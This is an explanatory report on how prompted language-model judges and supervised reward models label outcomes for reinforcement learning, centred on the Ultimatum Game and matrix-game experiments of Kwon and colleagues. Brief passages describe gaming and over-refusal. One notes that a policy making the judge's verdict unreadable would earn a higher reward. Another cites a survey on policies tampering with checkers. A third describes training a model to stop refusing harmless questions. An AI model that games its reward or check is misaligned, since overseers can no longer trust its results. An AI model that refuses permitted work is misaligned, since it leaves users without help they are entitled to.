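# How accurately prompted language model judges and supervised reward models label outcomes in reinforcement learning

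## How an outcome becomes a reward label, and how accuracy is measured

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent, a program that acts in some environment, receives a number called the *reward* for its actions, and training adjusts the agent to increase the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and one complete attempt at the task is an *episode*. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a thermostat with a target of 70°F as the simplest case. At each step, the policy turns the heater on or off based on the current temperature, and the reward is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the heater goes on and off at random, but after many episodes the policy heats the room when it is cold.

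An *outcome* is whatever the reward is for: an action, an answer, a final state or the full record of a run. Its *reward label* is the value it receives, usually 0 or 1. When the agent is a language model, an episode normally consists of one prompt and one finished answer, and a single reward covers the whole answer. An agent that operates a computer produces a much longer outcome. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected runs of up to a hundred steps of screenshots and actions.

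One line of code can compute the thermostat's reward. A program can also compute the reward for some much harder tasks, by comparing the last number in a mathematics solution with an answer key or by running generated code against tests. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge*, a tutorial for the company's training software, recommends using such a program whenever one is enough, because it is faster, cheaper and more stable than a model.

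Often no hand-written rule can label the outcome well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write that function. A rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone wanted. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about a "versatile" negotiator. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the task is to rewrite search queries for specialised documents, and only an expert in the regulations and the institution's vocabulary can tell a good rewrite from a bad one. With computer-use agents, the obstacle is partly labour,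 because each hand-written checker works for only one task, as Sun and colleagues point out. These checkers also can't label recorded runs whose environment no longer exists.

A model, rather than a person, labels each outcome because training may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues judged direct human feedback on that scale prohibitively expensive.

### Two kinds of labeller

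A *prompted judge* is a language model, or a vision-language model where the outcome includes images, that has had no training for this job and gets everything specific to the task from its prompt. In the form Kwon and colleagues introduced, the prompt joins four pieces of text: a description of the task, the user's objective (in words or through examples), the outcome (which a small program converts to text), and a question asking whether the outcome meets the objective. A second program, the parser, turns the reply into a 1 or a 0.

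Current software works the same way. The worked example in NVIDIA's tutorial trains a model to stop refusing harmless questions, such as how to kill a Linux process. The software fills a template with the question and the policy's answer and sends it to the judge at temperature 0, which keeps variation in the reply to a minimum. It then searches the reply for two fixed markers, "complied" and "refused", and the first one found sets the reward to 1 or 0 respectively. If neither appears, the reward is 0.5. Kwon and colleagues instead dropped any episode whose verdict their parser could not read. A reward of 0.5 still labels the episode, so a policy whose answers reliably made the judge's verdict unreadable would receive a higher reward than one that plainly failed.

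When quality depends on several criteria, the prompt can include a rubric. The judge assesses each criterion separately, and a formula combines the results into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks.

A *supervised reward model* starts from labelled examples instead of instructions. Suppose there are $n$ outcomes $x_i$ with labels $r_i$, each 1 or 0. The model has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and computes $p_\theta(x)$, its estimate of the probability that outcome $x$ is good. Training looks for the parameters that make the binary cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

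$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[r_i \log p_\theta(x_i) + (1-r_i)\log\big(1-p_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

For a good outcome, an estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most. After training, the model gives any new outcome a score between 0 and 1. The score can serve as the reward directly, or a *score cut-off*, commonly 0.5, can turn it into a yes or a no. (The cut-off is a property of the labeller. A *payoff threshold*, such as a rule that an offer is good from 30% of the money upwards, is part of the task definition.)

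A supervised reward model can be a very small network, such as the one with a single hidden layer of 32 units that Kwon and colleagues trained to compare with their judge in a bargaining game. It can also be a full language model with one small added layer that outputs a number. Lambert describes a variant for reasoning tasks, the outcome reward model, which outputs a probability at every token of the answer. Training pushes all these probabilities towards the same final label, and the user then takes their mean or minimum.

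Labels do not have to be absolute. Christiano and colleagues showed people two short video clips and asked which was better, because in some domains people find that easier than giving a score. The usual way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r_\theta(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$ depends only on the gap between the scores:

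$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the model predicts the recorded preference with probability 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.70. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless annotators by assuming a 10% chance of a random answer, which keeps every predicted preference between 5% and 95%.

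Adding ten points to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so a model trained on preferences with this loss ranks outcomes but has no built-in score that separates good from bad. Anyone who wants 0-or-1 labels from it has to find a cut-off using outcomes whose labels they already know.

The models described so far, usually called scalar reward models, output a number from an added layer. A *fine-tuned judge* keeps the language model's ordinary output and learns to write its verdict. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes the pairwise version. The model receives an instruction, the user's input and two responses, and training raises the probability of the token "A" when the first response is better. To score a single response, the model generates a reference response for comparison, judges the pair in both orders, and averages the two probabilities to cancel out bias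 towards one position.

The scalar model and the fine-tuned judge are mathematically similar. When the verdict can only be A or B, the probability of A is $\sigma(Z_A - Z_B)$, where the $Z$s are the model's raw scores for the two tokens, so the loss has the Bradley-Terry form. Wang and colleagues show that label smoothing, which shifts a fraction $\epsilon$ of the target probability to the wrong token, adds only a term $\epsilon(Z_A - Z_B)$ to the loss, which discourages extreme gaps. The practical difference is that a fine-tuned judge takes in an instruction along with the outcome, and a scalar model normally does not.

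| | Prompted judge | Scalar reward model | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | Instructions, perhaps a few examples | Labelled outcomes or preferences | Labelled outcomes or preferences, and an instruction |
| Input for each label | Instructions and outcome | Outcome, with the prompt that led to it | Instruction and outcome |
| Output | A written reply | One number | A written verdict |
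| Step from output to label | Parser | Score cut-off, or none | Parser, or the probability of the verdict token |
| Place of the task definition | The prompt | The trained parameters | Both |

### Where the true labels come from

Measuring a labeller's accuracy requires true labels for comparison. The clearest ones come from a known rule. Kwon and colleagues wrote such rules and used them to check the judge's labels, but left them out of the examples they gave the judge. A rule determines the correct label in each case, but it is still a stand-in for a person's judgment. For example, one of their rules counts a negotiator as versatile if it never makes the same proposal twice, and a user who asks for versatility may mean something else.

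Programs supply the true labels for much of mathematics and code, but they are less reliable than their reputation suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, identifies four sources of error: the reference answer, the step that extracts the answer from the response, the checker itself, and any access that lets the policy tamper with the check. It reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of mathematics solutions marked step by step.

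Two OpenAI audits found many flawed tasks in coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, which many laboratories relied on, uses tests to decide whether a model has fixed real software problems. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions, which amounts to at least 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation after *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Some of its tests require details that the task never mentions, so working code fails, while others barely check the requested feature, so incomplete code passes.

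For most other outcomes, human judgment determines the correct label, and people sometimes disagree. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students labelled 931 runs of phone-operating agents as successes or failures, and any two of them agreed 88.4% of the time. If all the annotators are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, each is right on about 94% of runs. The students then settled their disagreements by discussion, which should make the final labels more accurate than that. Sun and colleagues had three people label every run and two senior reviewers examine each run on which the three disagreed, which took roughly 800 hours in total. Under their deliberately strict standard, a run fails if the agent did not obtain or verify its answer through the environment, even when the answer is correct. Another careful team using a looser standard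 could label the same run a success without making a mistake.

Conversations are even harder to label. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. On those items, a judge giving binary verdicts agreed with them 93% of the time, and judges did worse where the people were more divided. Testing only on unanimous cases therefore overstates a labeller's accuracy, but testing on every case counts some of the annotators' errors against it.

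### Measures of accuracy

Every measure below comes from four counts. True positives (TP) are good outcomes that the labeller accepted, and false negatives (FN) are good outcomes that it rejected. False positives (FP) are bad outcomes that it accepted, and true negatives (TN) are bad outcomes that it rejected.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | Share of outcomes with the right label |
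| True-positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of good outcomes accepted |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of bad outcomes accepted |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of accepted outcomes that are good |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 | Mean success rate on good and on bad outcomes |
| Youden's J | TPR − FPR | 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance |

Accuracy is the figure that papers quote most readily, and it depends on something outside the labeller: the *base rate* $b$, the share of outcomes that are truly good. The labeller is right on a fraction TPR of the good outcomes and on a fraction 1 − FPR of the bad ones, so

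$$\text{accuracy} = b\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-b)(1-\text{FPR})$$

When $b$ is small, nearly all of the accuracy comes from the second term, and a labeller that always says no gets that term in full. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of them positive. A positive here is a violation rather than a good outcome, but the arithmetic is the same. The first row below adds a labeller that says no to everything.

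| Labeller | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 91.7% | 50% | 0 |
| Judge B | 0.57 | 0.08 | 90% | 75% | 0.49 |
| Judge A | 0.76 | 0.15 | 85% | 81% | 0.61 |

Ranking the three labellers by accuracy reverses their order by J and puts the one that carries no information first. Something similar happened in Kwon and colleagues' experiments. For the versatile style, their supervised model labelled 96% of outcomes "no", when about 70% were truly negative. Its accuracy was therefore at least 66%, but the agent trained on its labels did not learn the style.

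The base rate also changes during training, because training is meant to make good outcomes more common. A labeller with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 has a J of 0.6 at any base rate, but its accuracy and precision vary. When one outcome in ten is good, its accuracy is 72% and its precision is 25%, so three of every four rewards go to bad outcomes. When nine in ten are good, its accuracy rises to 88% and its precision to 96%.

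Accuracy on preference pairs measures something different from accuracy on single outcomes. Each pair contains one better and one worse answer, so the classes are balanced and random guessing is right 50% of the time. Collot and colleagues consider plain accuracy suitable for such pairs. But a reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly may still label single outcomes badly if its cut-off is too high or too low.

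With labels of 1 and 0, good outcomes earn an average reward of TPR and bad ones earn FPR, so J is the difference in average reward that the policy has to learn from. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives how J scales the training signal. However, J does not show whether a labeller's errors are rejected good outcomes or accepted bad ones. A labeller that accepts 60% of good outcomes and no bad ones has a J of 0.6, as does one that accepts every good outcome and 40% of bad ones. If one outcome in ten is good, all of the first labeller's rewards go to good outcomes, compared with about one in five of the second's.

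## Learning a payoff threshold from a few examples: the Ultimatum Game

In 2023, Kwon and colleagues published the first direct comparison of a prompted judge with a supervised reward model in reinforcement learning. The judge was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, in a version (text-davinci-002) that is now several generations old. The reward model was a neural network with only 32 hidden units. Both had to infer, from ten examples or from one, the smallest offer of money a particular user would want to accept. The task is simple enough that one can calculate how well any learner could do, which makes it easier to see where the judge's advantage came from. The paper also covers fairness concepts and negotiating styles.

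### The game, the rules and the prompts

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. Both players receive their shares if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything otherwise. Experiments in behavioural economics show that people often reject offers they find unfair to punish the proposer, even though accepting any positive offer would earn them more money. The lowest offer a person will accept varies from person to person, so two users could want agents that play the game differently.

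Kwon and colleagues trained agents to play the responder for five imaginary users, each with a different rule.

| Objective | What the responder should do |
|---|---|
| Low percentage | Reject offers below 30% of the money |
| High percentage | Reject offers below 60% of the money |
| Low payoff | Reject unfair offers below 10 dollars, but accept larger unfair ones |
| High payoff | Reject unfair offers below 100 dollars, but accept larger unfair ones |
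| Inequity aversion | Reject anything other than exactly 50% |

The 30% user is meant to be a student, and the 60% user someone wealthier. The outcome to be labelled consists of the offer and the responder's decision. Under the 30% rule, rejecting 2 dollars out of 10 is a good outcome and rejecting 4 dollars is a bad one.

The prompt has the four parts described earlier. In the task description that Kwon and colleagues print for the 30% rule, two players split 10 dollars. Ten examples then illustrate the objective. Each gives a split, the responder's decision and a question about whether the outcome was desirable, answered "yes" or "no" without explanation. The new outcome follows in the same form, with the answer left blank. Each question includes a definition of a desirable outcome as one in which the responder punishes the proposer's selfish behaviour, which hints that low offers should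 be rejected but doesn't give the 30% threshold.

The other version has a single example, in which the responder rejected 22 cents out of 10 dollars, and it includes an explanation instead of only an answer. The explanation, which follows the words "Let's think step by step", is that 22 cents is less than 3 dollars, so the responder should reject the offer and the outcome is desirable. The description of the new outcome ends with the same request for step-by-step reasoning.

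The network received the same examples encoded as numbers instead of text, which Kwon and colleagues consider the easier form of the problem. It could not take the explanation as input.

GPT-3 labeled 50 random test offers in advance, and the agent received the saved labels as rewards, which reduced the number of queries. The agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the reward of each available action and chooses the action with the higher estimate. It trained for 10,000 steps, and the whole experiment ran with three random seeds.

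### What the two labellers scored

GPT-3 and the network labelled the test offers about equally well when given ten examples. With one example, the network's accuracy dropped, but GPT-3 stayed accurate as long as the example included its explanation. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points on average, and the accuracy of the agents trained on its labels fell by about 29 points. Both GPT-3 and the network labelled every offer correctly under the 50% rule.

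| Average over objectives and seeds | GPT-3 | Network | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling accuracy | 0.91 | 0.67 | – |
| Accuracy of the trained agent | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

These averages combine the ten-example and one-example prompts. The labellers were about equally accurate with ten examples, so the 24-point gap must come mainly from the one-example prompts.

Kwon and colleagues also deleted the description of the game, but drew no firm conclusion about whether it helps. Without it, labelling accuracy rose by about 8% with one explained example and fell by about 4% with ten unexplained ones. With 50 test offers, these changes amount to only two to four labels.

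### How much ten offers can teach

Suppose that offers are spread evenly between 0 and 100% of the money, and that the user wants to reject every offer below a payoff threshold $t$. A learner is given the form of this rule but not the value of $t$. It estimates $t$ as the midpoint between the highest offer in its examples that the user would reject and the lowest that the user would accept. If all the examples lie on one side of the threshold, it uses 0 or 100% in place of the missing offer. It then mislabels only the offers between its estimate and $t$.

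With $n$ random examples, the nearest one below the threshold is about $1/n$ away on average, and so is the nearest one above. The estimate is wrong by half the difference between those two distances. Each distance roughly follows an exponential distribution, for which the average difference is again $1/n$, so the expected error is about $1/2n$. Ten examples therefore leave an error of about 5%. The exact formula, which allows for the ends of the range, is

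$$\text{expected error} = \frac{1+|1-2t|^{\,n+1}-t^{\,n+1}-(1-t)^{\,n+1}}{2(n+1)}$$

and for ten examples it gives 4.5% at both the 30% and the 60% threshold.

So it is unsurprising that the prompted judge and the supervised model are about equally accurate with ten examples. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to how easy the boundary is to learn. A far more capable judge could not do much better, because ten labelled offers don't contain enough information to place the threshold more precisely. It could improve only by using information about where thresholds tend to lie. For instance, if the threshold is 30% and the examples narrow it only to between 27% and 34%, a judge could find it exactly by assuming that people choose round numbers.

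With one example, the learner's prior knowledge matters much more. A learner that doesn't know the rule is a threshold might give every offer the label of its one example. At the 30% threshold, the example is an acceptable offer with probability 0.7, in which case the learner accepts everything and is right 70% of the time. Otherwise, it rejects everything and is right 30% of the time. The average accuracy is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$. At the 60% threshold, it is 52%, barely better than chance.

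The midpoint learner does much better with the same example. If the threshold is 30% and the example is an acceptable offer of 50%, the threshold must lie between 0 and 50%, so the learner estimates 25% and mislabels 5% of offers. If the example is a 10% offer that the user would reject, it estimates 55% and mislabels 25%. Its average accuracy over every possible example is 85.5%.

| Learner | Accuracy at the 30% threshold | Accuracy at the 60% threshold |
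|---|---|---|
| Repeats the label of its one example | 58% | 52% |
| Midpoint rule, no examples | 80% | 90% |
| Midpoint rule, one example | 85.5% | 87% |
| Midpoint rule, three examples | 90.3% | 89.4% |
| Midpoint rule, ten examples | 95.5% | 95.5% |

Knowing the form of the rule raises accuracy by 27.5 points at the 30% threshold and 35 points at the 60% threshold. The example itself adds very little. With no examples, the midpoint learner guesses a threshold of 50%, which already labels 80% or 90% of offers correctly, depending on the true threshold. At the 60% threshold, one random example makes the learner slightly less accurate on average.

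A small network starts without such knowledge. Trained on a single labelled offer, it can minimize its loss by predicting that label for every offer. Kwon and colleagues report that the network labelled its one training example correctly for all five rules, but it could have done this by giving every offer the same label.

### What the explanation added

Without the explanation, GPT-3 seems to have made little use of knowledge it could have supplied itself. Text about the Ultimatum Game commonly describes people rejecting low offers and accepting high ones, and the prompt mentions punishing selfish behaviour. Yet removing the explanation lowered average accuracy by 32 points, from at most 100% to at most 68%. The midpoint learner would average about 86% over the two percentage rules. The comparison is rough, because the measured drop is an average over several rules and the real offers may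 not have been evenly spread. Even so, GPT-3 with one unexplained example seems to have been closer to a learner that repeats the example's label than to one that assumes a threshold.

No learner could have been very accurate from the example without an explanation. Kwon and colleagues used the same proposals for both percentage rules, and rejecting 22 cents out of 10 dollars is a good outcome under either rule. If both users' prompts contained that example and no explanation, the prompts were identical, and so were the judge's labels. But the two users need opposite labels for offers between 30% and 60%. If offers are evenly spread, 30% of them fall in this range, and the judge mislabels each of these for one of the users. Its average accuracy over both users therefore cannot exceed 85%.

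The explanation removes this limit because it gives the threshold of 3 dollars out of 10, or 30%. Kwon and colleagues stress that they did not explicitly mention the user's objective in the prompt. That is accurate for the ten-example version, but the explained example contains the only number in the rule. The judge then only has to compare each new offer with 3 dollars and give a verdict. It still needs some knowledge to recognise that 3 dollars is a general threshold and not a fact about one offer, and the network had access to none of this. Still, only the ten-example version tests whether a labeller can infer a threshold rather than apply one it has been given.

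The distinction matters because Kwon and colleagues recommend examples for users who would struggle to name an exact percentage, such as 32.4%, but who know which splits they would be happy with. Such a user could not have written the explanation. Anyone who could write it could also write a one-line program that labels every offer correctly, without a judge or a network.

Removing the explanation also removed both the stated threshold and the demonstration of how to write out a comparison before giving a verdict. Writing out intermediate steps often improves a language model's answers. An explanation that reasoned about the offer without stating a threshold, for example by calling 22 cents an insultingly small share, would have separated the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the number. Kwon and colleagues did not report such a test for this game.

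More recent work shows that explanations can help even when they do not state the rule. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, tested four language models on six benchmarks, using prompts with a few solved examples. On classification tasks, adding a written explanation to each example often raised accuracy. In mathematics, the effect depended more on the model and on who or what had written the explanation. Explanations from another language model often worked about as well as those written by people, when both the model and the people knew the correct answers. A user who can label a few outcomes may therefore not have to write the explanations too.

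Dhaini and colleagues also paired examples with the wrong explanations, taken at random from other examples in the same dataset or from a different dataset. The prompts were partly robust to this, which suggests that the match between an explanation and its example accounts for only some of the benefit. A similar control would have been useful in the Ultimatum Game. If GPT-3 had stayed accurate after the limit in its explanation was changed from 3 dollars to 6, it would have been relying on something other than the explanation.

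### How fair the comparison was

Kwon and colleagues put the network at a disadvantage by withholding the explanation, but they favoured it when choosing its final version. They trained it for five passes over the examples and kept the version that was most accurate on the 50 test offers. Choosing a model on its test data inflates its score, because the version is chosen partly for its luck on those offers. The true gap with one example may therefore be somewhat wider than reported, and GPT-3 could have a small advantage at ten examples, where the two scored nearly the same.

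The experiment was too small to show which labeller is more accurate with ten examples. Two labellers that are each right about 95% of the time can easily score several percentage points apart on 50 offers by chance. The results also depend on which examples are drawn, and Kwon and colleagues drew only one set of ten. Roughly one random set in ten would leave the midpoint learner with an error above 10%, because no example fell close enough to the threshold on one side.

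Accuracy is also hard to compare across thresholds, because the share of good outcomes changes with the threshold. In the printed examples the responder always rejects. If the test outcomes followed the same pattern and the offers were evenly spread, 30% of outcomes would be good under the low-percentage rule and 60% under the high-percentage rule. Always answering "no" would then be 70% accurate under the first rule, and always answering "yes" would be 60% accurate under the second. The network's overall average of 67% lies between these figures, although both constant labellers have a Youden's J of 0. True-positive and false-positive rates for each threshold would show whether the network had learned anything from one example, but the paper measures labelling by accuracy.

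The dollar rules are harder to learn than they look because each combines two conditions, one on the share offered and one on the amount. Under the 10-dollar rule, the responder should reject 8 dollars out of 40, which is both unfair and small. It should accept 8 dollars out of 12, which is small but generous, and 20 dollars out of 100, which is unfair but large. Ten random offers may include few examples of one of these cases. The network got one of its ten training examples wrong under the 10-dollar rule and none under the others. The difficulty depends on the sums being divided. If every sum were the same size, the two conditions would reduce to a single percentage threshold, and the calculation above would apply again.

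The perfect scores on the 50% rule are probably very weak evidence that the labellers learned it. The printed splits are random amounts specified to the cent, and 10 dollars can be divided in 1,001 ways, only one of which is equal. If every split is equally likely, there is about a 5% chance that any of the 50 test offers is equal. Otherwise, the responder should reject every offer in the test, and a labeller that always approves of rejection gets a perfect score. Kwon and colleagues call the perfect scores trivial and leave this rule out of their charts. If the overall averages include the rule, it raises both labellers' averages and narrows the gap between them.

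### Evidence from later models

No published study appears to have repeated this comparison with a current model, even though Kwon and colleagues released their prompts and training code, which they last updated in June 2023. *Social Contract AI* (2023) uses the same game, but it tests whether an AI assistant can pick up users' norms rather than how accurately a model labels someone else's decisions. The assistant proposes splits, and the study measures how closely the shares it offers match those proposed by simulated users.

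*Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Nguyen and Grover, 2024) provides the closest evidence on inferring a boundary from examples alone. The researchers gave language models up to 256 labelled points, each described by two numbers, then mapped each model's boundary by asking it to classify a grid of 2,500 points. Even in the simplest task, where a straight line separated the two classes, the language models they mapped, including GPT-4o, divided the grid into irregular patches, where a small change in the numbers could flip the label. Standard classifiers trained on the same kind of data produced smooth boundaries.

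The patches did not always reduce accuracy. With more examples, two of the open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, improved about as fast as a small neural network, which fits the near parity that Kwon and colleagues found at ten examples. But the boundary changed when Zhao and colleagues shuffled the examples or renamed the labels, and neither change should affect a learner that has found the rule. In the Ultimatum Game, a judge with such a patchy boundary might approve of rejecting offers of 24% and 26% of the money but not 25%, which is inconsistent with any single threshold.

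Further training helped only when it taught the model about the type of task. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the 128 examples from one task left its boundary ragged. Zhao and colleagues then trained a Llama model on 1,000 artificial classification tasks, and its boundaries on new tasks became smoother when they adjusted certain layers. The midpoint learner has the same advantage, because the kind of rule it looks for is set before it sees an example. The points in this study were also numbers without a story, so the models could not use ideas of fairness or selfishness to find the boundary. The models are now old, and the result may not hold for those of late 2026.

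Applying a stated threshold is much easier, even for small models. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) tested three open models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters, a small fraction of GPT-3's size. Each prompt contained a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight worked examples and a new number. In English, the models answered 96.1%, 99.6% and 100% of the items correctly. Across six languages, including Tamil and Sinhala, the lowest accuracy was 92.6%. The task resembles the explained prompt in the Ultimatum Game because the prompt states the threshold and the model only has to apply it.

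Correct answers alone do not show that a model is testing the number, since it could be copying the label of a similar example. To check, Thavarasa and Sukumar took runs in which the number passed the test and replaced the models' internal state at one layer with the state from runs in which the number failed. In the middle layers, this flipped the answer almost every time. When the replacement came from a run in which the number also passed but the rule had the two answer words swapped, the answer hardly ever changed. So the middle layers hold the result of the comparison separately from the answer word, which later layers choose. A judge that worked this way would compare each offer with the limit and then turn the result into a verdict.

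Their task is simpler than labelling an Ultimatum Game, where the judge must also consider whether the responder accepted or rejected, and where offers can differ from the threshold by a cent. Still, their result makes it likely that a current judge would apply a stated threshold almost without error. It is less clear how well a judge would infer an unstated threshold from a handful of choices, which is when a user most needs help. A new experiment to measure this would have to draw many sets of examples for each threshold, include explanations that give a reason without a number, and choose the network's final version using offers outside the test set.

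## Labelling fairness concepts and negotiating styles

In the Ultimatum Game, a labeller had to find one number. Kwon and colleagues also tested two other kinds of objective. In the matrix games, the user named a fairness concept and GPT-3 had to apply it without examples. In the negotiation, the user wanted a style such as stubbornness, which might only become visible over several turns. Agents trained on GPT-3's labels did well in both experiments.

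### Four fairness concepts

In a matrix game, two players choose their actions at the same time, and the pair of choices determines what each receives. Kwon and colleagues used four well-known games with two actions per player: Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. So each game has four possible outcomes. The agent picks both players' actions, so it only has to learn which outcome to choose.

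The user's objective was one of four concepts:

- **Total welfare:** the sum of the two rewards is as large as possible.
- **Equality:** both players receive the same reward.
- **Rawlsian fairness**, named after the philosopher John Rawls: the smaller of the two rewards is as large as possible.
- **Pareto-optimality:** no other outcome gives one player more without giving the other less.

In Chicken, each player can give way or hold firm, and both do badly if neither gives way. With the payoffs that Kwon and colleagues print, the concepts select different outcomes:

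| Option | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Smaller reward | Good under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both give way | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | All four concepts |
| B: only player 1 gives way | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Total welfare, Pareto-optimality |
| C: only player 2 gives way | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Total welfare, Pareto-optimality |
| D: neither gives way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Equality |

Option D is good under equality even though it is the worst outcome for both players, so an agent that learned to choose it would count as fully accurate.

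Total welfare and Rawlsian fairness select different outcomes in only one of the four games, Chicken. In the other three, a judge that confused the two concepts would still label the outcomes correctly. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 1,535 scenarios based on six kinds of game. Total welfare, Rawlsian fairness and a third measure of welfare selected the same best outcome in every scenario except those based on Chicken.

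The prompt listed the four outcomes as lettered options, without the name of the game, and asked which satisfied the concept. It ended with the start of a definition, such as "Total welfare is", so GPT-3 had to define the concept before applying it. There were no examples to train a network on, so the baseline was GPT-3 itself, given the same options but asked only which ones the players should select.

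### What the scores mean

GPT-3 scored 0.61 on average when the prompt named the concept and 0.19 when it did not. This scoring is much stricter than ordinary labelling accuracy, because an answer that included any wrong outcome scored 0. Kwon and colleagues also report the scores for random answers, which average 0.125. Those scores are consistent with partial credit, in which an answer with no wrong outcomes earns the fraction of the correct outcomes that it names.

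When the concept is total welfare in Chicken, naming only option A correctly labels two of the four outcomes, A and D, and scores a third of a point. Naming all four options correctly labels three outcomes but scores zero. A labeller that tosses a coin for each option would have a labelling accuracy of 50%, four times its score. The 0.61 therefore isn't comparable with GPT-3's 0.91 in the Ultimatum Game.

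GPT-3 defined three of the concepts correctly but got Rawlsian fairness only partly right. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual definition, maximising the utility of the worst-off individual. GPT-3 instead described the minimum reward one player could get if the other maximised their own reward. This confuses Rawls's idea with a similarly named idea from game theory, about what a player can secure against an opponent.

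The mistake matters in Chicken, where player 2 does best by holding firm if player 1 gives way (option B) and by giving way if player 1 holds firm (option C). Taken literally, GPT-3's definition therefore never leads to option A, the only correct answer. A user could fix this by writing the definition into the prompt, but the experiment was meant to test whether the name alone was enough. Even with a correct definition, GPT-3 sometimes mislabelled an outcome because it reasoned badly about whether the outcome satisfied the definition.

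The trained agents were more accurate than the labels, averaging 88%, with 100% for total welfare and equality and 75% for the other two concepts. An agent chooses only one outcome, so when several are good, it can still choose correctly if GPT-3 identifies one and misses the others. Agents trained without a stated objective averaged 54%, not far above the 45% expected from choosing outcomes at random.

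The experiment covered only sixteen combinations of game and concept. Kwon and colleagues tuned the wording of the prompt on Battle of the Sexes, which was also one of the four test games. They read GPT-3's replies by hand because the format varied too much, so the experiment did not test a fully automatic labeller.

### Memory or calculation

To test whether GPT-3 had remembered the games instead of working out the answers, Kwon and colleagues scrambled the payoffs. In Chicken, for example, the (2, 2) outcome moved from option A to option B. Scrambling does not change which pairs of rewards each concept selects, so it should not affect a judge that calculates the answers. Naming the concept raised the score by 48 points with the regular order but by only 36 with the scrambled one. (The averages of 0.61 and 0.19 differ by 42 points, halfway between these gains, so they appear to combine both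 versions.) Kwon and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had seen the usual payoffs in its training data.

A preference for the first option could produce the same drop. In Chicken, a labeller that always answered "A" without reading the payoffs would average 0.54 over the four concepts with the regular order and 0.17 with the scrambled order. Its labels for the regular order would train a perfectly accurate agent. GPT-3's score fell by much less across the four games, so it must have done some calculation, but the test can't distinguish memory from a habit of choosing option A.

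Later studies found both problems in newer models, though they tested the models as players rather than judges. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, for Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. The model recognised familiar games, but on unnamed two-by-two games with random payoffs it came close to an equilibrium only 34% of the time, counting the best of four attempts. A simple rule that picks the action with the best worst case came close 72% of the time. Success on famous games is therefore poor evidence that a model is calculating. However, finding an equilibrium is harder than adding two rewards, so these results are little guide to how often such a model would mislabel total welfare.

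Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open models in several games. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points, but changing only how the same information was presented altered behaviour in just 8 of 71 comparisons. Bin Tareaf also changed the Ultimatum Game so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 of the 100 points. Only the model trained to reason then set its acceptance threshold at the level the new payoffs required.

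Anyone who uses a judge for such concepts can easily guard against both problems by shuffling the options and checking that the judge's labels depend on the payoffs. But when the payoffs are this explicit, a few lines of code would label every outcome correctly.

### Four styles in Deal or No Deal

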